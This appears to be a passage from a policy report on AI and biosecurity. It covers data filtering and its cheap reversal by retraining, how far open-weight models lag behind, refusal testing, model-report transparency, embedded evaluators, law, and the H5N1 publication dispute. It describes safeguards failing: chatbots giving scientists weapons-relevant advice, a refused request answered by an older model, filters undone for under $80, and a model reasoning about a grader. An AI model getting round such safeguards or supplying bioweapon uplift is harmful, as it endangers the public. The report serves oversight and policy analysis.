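In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison by training protein models from scratch with and without viral proteins. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the design of ESM-2, the model that other developers in biology most often build on.

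They tested whether each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. It hurt larger models more. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only 36% as much over the same range of sizes (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

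The loss was uneven. A single family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the decline in the largest model's ability to fill in hidden parts. It was also the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, and the only one for which Maiwald and colleagues were confident that filtering had damaged the prediction of mutations. Filtering could therefore look effective on average while offering almost no protection against a virus that biosecurity specialists worry about more.

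Someone who had the removed data could restore nearly all of the lost performance on the first two tests for less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. The computing cost excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, since it rose with model size.

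None of the tests measured the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet has a good way to translate such scores into biological risk. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless considered their main conclusion a possible information hazard. They published it to show that developers need other safeguards, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for reversing the filter.

An earlier study of language models seemed more encouraging. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Existing safeguards for open-weight models usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

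| | Protein models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Maiwald and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Size | 8 million to 3 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| What the strictest filter removed | All viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of entries | Documents containing terms linked to dual-use biology, about 8% to 9% of the total |
| Effect on other abilities | Very small | None observed |
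| Computing cost of undoing it | Less than 80 dollars | About 50 dollars |

The 50-dollar figure is Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of what 10,000 steps would cost at current prices. The two studies are compatible. Filtering is much harder to undo than other safeguards for open-weight models, but computing is so cheap that undoing the filtering still costs less than 100 dollars. An attacker would also need suitable data and enough skill to retrain a model, and some attackers lack both.

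Another weakness of filtered language models is that they can still use the hazardous material removed from their training data if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering should be one defence among several. They released their models and data so that others could study them. Maiwald and colleagues made the opposite choice a year later.

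### What this means for data and weights

Supporters of open release can still make a case for filtering. It hinders ordinary science very little, and a virologist who needs the missing ability can restore it for the same 80 dollars. It may also stop people who don't know how to retrain a model. But if the unfiltered model would be too dangerous to release, a developer can't rely on filtering alone, and the results support keeping the weights private.

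Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues also strengthen the argument for controlling data. When they removed only some families of viruses from the data, the models became worse on those families and changed little on the others, so the models did not work out the missing families from related ones. This is some of the first direct evidence for the assumption behind the Biosecurity Data Levels, that a model mostly learns what its data directly describe. If an attacker can't get the data, cheap computing doesn't help. Epoch AI likewise thinks that a lack of data limits biological AI more than a lack of computing power does.

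The evidence has two limits. The filtered models still made about a third of the progress on mutations in viral proteins, so some of that ability must come from proteins that nobody would think of restricting. The proposed levels apply only to new data, and the data that developers left out of Evo 2 and ESM3 were already public.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, a few weeks after rating ChatGPT agent High for biology, OpenAI released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. It had filtered some hazardous material out of the training data, but it didn't assume that the filtering would remain effective. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at harmful biology, then tested it.

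This worst-case version performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It might have increased biological capability slightly over the open-weight models already available, but not substantially. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The second comparison is an example of marginal-risk reasoning, and independent figures roughly support it. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score of general ability. The larger gpt-oss model scores about 141, compared with 142 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 146 for a model that Alibaba released that July, both of which were free to download before gpt-oss. The scores are uncertain by several points and don't measure biology separately, but they don't suggest that OpenAI's model was more capable than the best open models already available.

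Testing the most dangerous version of an open-weight model that an attacker could make is much more informative than testing the version the developer ships. The result becomes less reliable over time, because people can keep improving the same weights with methods that OpenAI's researchers didn't have. The estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI could defend its release by pointing to Chinese models that were already free, and a Chinese developer can now do the same by pointing to gpt-oss. Gpt-oss would have added more risk by the stricter baseline of Kapoor and colleagues, which is a world without open models.

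### How far open-weight models lag behind

Most of the leading open-weight chatbots now come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba. Researchers measure how far each chatbot lags behind closed models by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between the two releases.

The estimated gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the tests used. Epoch AI uses its general index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) includes some unpublished tests, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives one of its results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, is about hacking, as is the latest estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing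 in Kimi-K3* comes closest to biosecurity because it tests drug discovery and biological data analysis. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best | General ability | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
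| CAISI, on a model released in June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI, on models released up to June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| LatchBio, on a model released in July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Drug discovery and biological data | 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Time to match an earlier closed model's score | 3 months |
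| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | The same | 6 months |

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. LatchBio noticed something similar with Kimi K3. Its coding scores rivalled those of the newest closed models, but in biology it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It also kept reasoning about how a "grader" would mark its answers, even when there was none.

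In virology the lag may once have been very small. In April 2025, eWeek reported that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on a test of specialist questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and DeepSeek-R1, which had been free to download since January, scored 38.6%. A free model was therefore beating experts on this test before Anthropic first released a model with biological classifiers.

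Open-weight models also refuse fewer hazardous biology questions than closed models do. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts it wrote, some hazardous and some harmless. Its report, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, found that the strictest closed model refused almost all of the hazardous prompts, but no open-weight model refused even half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

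SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security as long as capable, permissive models are free. This is probably true of abilities the free models already have, but the safeguards still limit access to abilities that only the closed models have. SecureBio's test also recorded only whether a model answered, and an answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

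### How much time withholding buys

These estimates suggest that keeping a general chatbot's weights private delays free access to similar abilities by about four to eight months. The delay might be closer to ten months if private tests are more accurate.

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models overtook two of the models that prompted the first biological safeguards within nine months. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scores about 143, and an open-weight model from Alibaba passed it two months later, in July. GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, scores 150. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher in April 2026, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but since spring 2026 people have probably been able to download a model about as helpful to a novice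 as the ones that worried developers in 2025.

A lag of four to eight months is long enough for software defences but too short for most physical ones unless work on them has already begun. The DNA companies that Microsoft warned had about five months to update their screening software. The first mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 took about 11 months.

The lag before open-weight models catch up also helps only if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag in hacking capabilities as time for defenders to prepare. In biology, a developer can provide the same warning by withholding the weights and promptly telling health authorities and DNA companies what the model can do. If the developer also keeps the capability secret, defenders may learn of it only when an open-weight model has it too. Early warning will matter most if a model crosses the higher of the developers' thresholds, which covers serious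 help to experts. Governments would be wise to assume that an open-weight equivalent could follow within a year.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so not everyone can run a leading one at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. People who rent computing power can run larger open-weight models without waiting that long.

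Politics could lengthen the lag. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for more open source and for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. NTI notes that Alibaba may be turning to closed releases to focus on profit. Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, free models would improve more slowly, but the existing copies would remain.

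For biological AI models, there is often no lag between the leading model and open ones. Universities build most of these models, and in some cases, such as Evo 2, the leading model is open. Withholding would have to begin with developers who currently see publication as part of their job.

### Rediscovery and theft

Other developers can reach the same capability without access to the original model. Two master's students replicated the largest GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it, a delay similar to today's. Developers can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Safeguards that block answers about hazardous biology may slow distillation in that field because they leave fewer answers to train on.

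Partial disclosure can make rediscovery easier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had worked out how to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser by studying fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each working attack cost about $1,000.

Laboratory results should be harder to rediscover than software flaws or a chatbot's abilities. If researchers agreed not to do the experiments that Esvelt wants to stop, a pandemic-capable virus might stay unidentified for years, because identifying it would take physical work that few people are able and willing to do. That makes withholding more promising for a few biological findings than for general AI models. The advantage would shrink if models learned to predict such results from public data.

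Theft could quickly end a developer's lead. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Under managed access, every new user who downloads the weights adds to the risk of a leak. A state that stole a leading model would probably keep it to itself, so the public might never hear of the theft.

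## Can outsiders check safety claims when the details are secret?

Keeping a model's weights private may give defenders a few more months, but outsiders then depend on the developer's account of what the model can do. Most readers can't repeat the tests behind a rating such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, but they can ask whether the developer has explained enough for a specialist to follow its reasoning, and whether anyone independent has seen the details it withheld.

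### What a reader needs to know

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the company should report | Why it matters |
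|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability the test concerns, the scores that would cause worry, and a sample question | A high score may have little to do with weapons |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and format of the questions, and who or what marked the answers | A short or badly marked test proves little |
| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards in force, and how hard testers tried to get the model's best work | A model that refuses to answer can look ignorant |
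| Model performance | Typical and best scores, with their uncertainty | One lucky run can mislead |
| Baseline | How human experts, or some other comparison, scored | 60% may be far above or far below an expert |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, how long staff had to consider it, and who disagreed | The same score can support opposite decisions |

In one of the standard's invented examples, a company decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it can, and would lead to more tests. A company that chose the cut-off after the test could set it to make the result look as good as possible. Mowshowitz complains of the same kind of omission with Mythos 5.2, saying that Anthropic never made clear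 what result would have changed its decision.

Very little of this information is dangerous. Sample questions are the obvious exception, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out their sensitive parts. Their example hides the pathogen and the method but gives the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty, which was about average for the test. A specialist could use this to judge how demanding the test was without learning the sensitive details.

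The STREAM standard measures only how well a company reports its tests. A high score means that outsiders have the information they need to argue about whether a model is safe. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because a company could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet it. They were among the most detailed reports of the time. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or nothing at all.

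Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (for example, one applies if people marked the answers and another if a program did), and Reed and colleagues' summary lists 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of the 16, at least one report met it in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully and saying what evidence would have shown that the company's conclusion was wrong.

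Reports on individual tests met fewer of the criteria than the combined figures suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another set of questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies left out different things, so each could have improved its report a good deal by including what the others had.

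Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Google DeepMind's comparison alone showed only that the model was somewhat better than its predecessors, which is much less worrying.

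The o3 report shows how a small omission can hide progress. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. On an easier version, where the model picks one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, where they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

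The most likely explanation is that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. Readers of the o3 report had good reason to think that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at this kind of virology. OpenAI said which format it had used, but not that the format might hide a difference. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio published the harder method only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to a different test.

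A sentence warning that the test might have reached its ceiling would not have helped an attacker, because it reveals nothing about viruses or how to get past o3's safeguards. At most, an attacker could have inferred that o3 was better than o1, but they would presumably have tried the newest model first anyway.

### Reports since then

Readers still find the 2026 reports uneven. Mowshowitz says in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's report on that model lacks many things found in Anthropic's reports. OpenAI's later account of GPT-6 Astra was more informative in places. For the unpublished Gryphon test, it gave the number of questions, the expert baseline and two ways of counting refusals, which is much of what STREAM recommends reporting.

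Even a thorough model report describes a model only as it was at launch, and developers keep adjusting their safeguards afterward. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using the same 542 biology prompts as its earlier study of refusals. Most models changed little between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57%, a large difference for a biologist deciding whether to use it.

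SecureBio doesn't need a developer's permission to run this check, because anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it questions. Claims about refusals are therefore among the easiest safety claims for outsiders to verify. The check is much less useful for learning what a model could do with its safeguards removed. For a closed model, usually only the developer and its chosen testers can find that out.

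### Vouching for what the public can't see

Companies can let an independent body read what they withhold. The body then makes an attestation, a public statement confirming that it has seen the details and giving its conclusions. Under STREAM, a company loses no marks for leaving out sensitive information if it gives that information to a body such as a government AI institute and includes the attestation in its report.

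For one of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, the answers to more than two dozen of its own questions, and the passages missing from the public version. A later review shows what such access can achieve, although it concerned AI that speeds up AI research rather than the life sciences. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

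Anthropic's public statement was true but easy to misread, and only someone who had seen both versions could have said so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An equivalent in biology would be a model that a company publicly rated just below CB-2 while privately thinking it could be above.

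An attestation is more useful if it also describes its gaps, which can be done in one sentence without revealing any secrets. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted METR's review and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing else important to its conclusions had been redacted.

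Government institutes are well placed to check safety claims about biology because they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes and three private laboratories on testing, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of o3. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". If the company chooses which findings to publish, though, readers learn that government institutes tested the model but may not learn what they concluded.

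### Private tests and paid testers

When a benchmark is private, outsiders can't judge whether its questions are good. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one representative question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have helped a great deal and kept the other 32 secret.

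A test of that size is also imprecise. Suppose a model answers 26 of 33 questions correctly, or 79%. If the questions are a random sample of those the company might have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 89%, so the model might be no better than an expert who scores 70%. With ten times as many questions and the same percentage, the interval would be about 74% to 83%, and the model would almost certainly be better than the expert. If the company publishes the number of questions and the expert score, readers can work this out without seeing the questions.

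A private test is stronger evidence when an outside body owns it. The same questions can then go to several companies, and none of them can design the test to favor its own model. But readers can compare the results only if the companies report them in the same way. All three of the 2025 reports used a form of SecureBio's virology test, but Google DeepMind's was the only one to give confidence intervals and the only one without a human baseline.

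Companies also pay experts to attack their safeguards before release, usually under an agreement not to reveal what they find. The agreement lets testers work with material too dangerous to publish, but it also lets the company control what becomes public. Even evaluators who publish their work have accepted strict terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including a version without safeguards, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the tests. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

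### The transcripts that scientists gave to the press

In April 2026 several scientists bypassed these channels. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* draws on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave advice on matters such as obtaining materials, releasing a biological agent and avoiding detection. Some of these conversations were with publicly available models.

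David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for its maker in 2025. He said it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and where to release it, and answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added some safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. His confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company, so other outsiders couldn't test whether it had fixed the problem.

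Kevin Esvelt supplied some of the other transcripts, though he has argued that each extra mention of a dangerous idea does a little harm. He and his colleagues worried that news articles could guide attackers, but hoped public attention would push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt thinks companies can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, so he also had private ways to warn them.

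The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's chats to be public and harmless, but added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI said that one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

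Readers of the article couldn't settle this dispute either, because The New York Times withheld the pathogens' names and other specifics. It showed the transcripts to seven experts and quoted some of their opinions, which amounts to an attestation by journalists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The article discloses that the newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time.

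The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of uplift because there was no comparison group. One Midwestern scientist received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He judged them partly inaccurate but thought they could still help significantly. However, the novices in the laboratory trial struggled with similar work even with AI.

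The reporters also found a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards that the company's published account of them would probably not have revealed. Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed its filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss a particular threat to crops. When the reporters asked about it, Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an older model, which answered in detail. Anthropic said the switch was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. That may be right on average, but the switch did not work well in this case.

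Companies can change a chatbot's filter within days, so coordinated disclosure suits this kind of discovery fairly well, as long as the published account leaves out the biology. The article mostly did so, and was probably only a small attention hazard because AI companies were already saying much the same about their own models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testers see a nearly finished model for a few weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company would rather show it to evaluators, who can publish their evidence and conclusions, than release it publicly.

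Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with assessors from four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
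|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models secretly work against their developer | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Six people with internal tools | Six people for four months, with limits on talking to staff | Six weeks with a handful of models |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including what Apollo couldn't assess | Its own report, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
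| Company's right to redact | Some sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The other two organisations at OpenAI are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in a large training run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

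Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have become looser. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither and asked only for minor changes. But a reader can't put much weight on a favourable review if the company could have stopped an unfavourable one. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, therefore treats the removal of the veto as the main news about the new agreement.

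OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have very narrow access and cannot read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

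OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects the access to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts that its access is not comparable to an employee's but calls the pilot a first step. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Openly reporting an inconclusive result would still be more useful to the public than reporting nothing.

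Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

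An evaluator's funding can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing, equipment and office space, which removes one conflict of interest, but not every evaluator could easily afford to do the same.

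Each evaluator that holds secret details is another place someone could steal them from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models, and in May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of theft is a good reason to show evaluators the details of a biological hazard on the developer's own computers.

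None of the assessments at OpenAI is about biology. This may matter less than it seems, because the public can misuse only the version of the model it is given, and SecureBio can test that version from outside the company. However, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors for 11 months, and testing the public version of Claude could not have revealed this. An evaluator inside the company who checked which safeguards covered which users might have found it.

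### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. The table compares the main rules as adopted in 2025.

| | What the public gets | What the government gets | What a company can leave out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of risk assessments from the largest developers | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Details it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
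| New York's RAISE Act | A safety protocol | Safety incidents within 72 hours | In the version that legislators passed in June 2025, details affecting public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally protected information |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | The framework and the model reports themselves | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

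SB 53 has the clearest rule on redaction. A company that redacts information must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has cited "public safety" to hide something else.

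New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have let state officials request the safety protocol almost unredacted. Such access is a sensible way to handle a biological hazard, provided the officials have the expertise to understand the protocol and the security to protect it.

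Signing the European code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the most information to the regulator and promise the public rather little. They are also expected to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, whereas SB 53 requires the largest developers only to say how far they used them. Members of the US Congress have proposed national rules, but none had become law by early December 2026.

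All three sets of rules allow secrecy for commercial reasons as well as for safety, and they concentrate on large general-purpose models. SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A university that releases a biological AI model will usually be far below both thresholds, so none of these laws would require it to publish a risk assessment.

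### Hazard or embarrassment?

Companies have a motive to call embarrassing information hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues cite several companies in other industries that hid damaging information, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. An AI company that withheld an alarming test result could say that disclosing it would be dangerous. That is a more respectable reason than Volkswagen or Merck could give, and outsiders would have more trouble disproving it.

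Developers reply that the hazards are real and that they publish much that makes them look bad. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic downgraded one of its earlier verdicts in the same document that revealed the gap in its biology classifiers. Anthropic also says that some of what it withholds is commercially sensitive, so it is not claiming that every omission protects the public.

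Readers can use the STREAM results to test the charge by asking which of the missing items could have helped an attacker. A full account of elicitation might have, since it explains how to get the most from a model, though a company's rivals would also like to have it. The expert baseline, the number of questions and the evidence that would change the company's mind would not have helped an attacker. The risk of misuse therefore explains only a small part of what was missing in 2025. Companies need not have left out the rest to avoid embarrassment. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports in a hurry, and the information about human experts that Google DeepMind left out had already appeared in other people's papers.

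Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on evaluators' private judgement, even if everyone is honest. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure, and argues that the field can't develop standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. The objection is weaker in biology, where there is more agreement on which abilities are dangerous and much of the evidence can be public. But it still applies to the upper thresholds, CB-2 and Critical, where the tests are least settled and the details most sensitive.

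A company could make its omissions easier to trust by labelling each one as hazardous or commercial and letting an evaluator confirm the labels. SB 53 already requires the company to give a reason for omissions, but it doesn't require anyone independent to check that reason. An evaluator could report that a passage labelled hazardous contained only a disappointing test score, without revealing any biological details.

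## What restriction costs science, and who should decide

An independent evaluator can check a company's reasons for withholding information, but someone still has to decide whether to withhold it, and some of the burden falls on scientists who wanted it. In the best-documented example, which did not involve AI, the US government tried in December 2011 to keep parts of two bird flu papers out of print, then gave up four months later.

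### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012, nearly all after close contact with infected poultry. Nobody knew whether the virus could spread easily between people. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) separately altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*.

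The government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the panel it had set up after the anthrax letters. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, couriers began delivering copies to eight members on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, and the board deliberated for five and a half weeks.

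The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general finding but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In an explanation reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and argued that countries could start preparing for a natural pandemic once they knew the virus could change in this way. The signatories included Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who have since raised similar worries about AI.

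Fouchier's group thought the details were the useful part of the research. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012) quotes the researchers' argument that if health officials knew which genetic changes mattered, finding them in wild viruses should prompt officials to control outbreaks more aggressively. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days while the dispute went on, but the pause lasted a year.

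### A secure channel that nobody built

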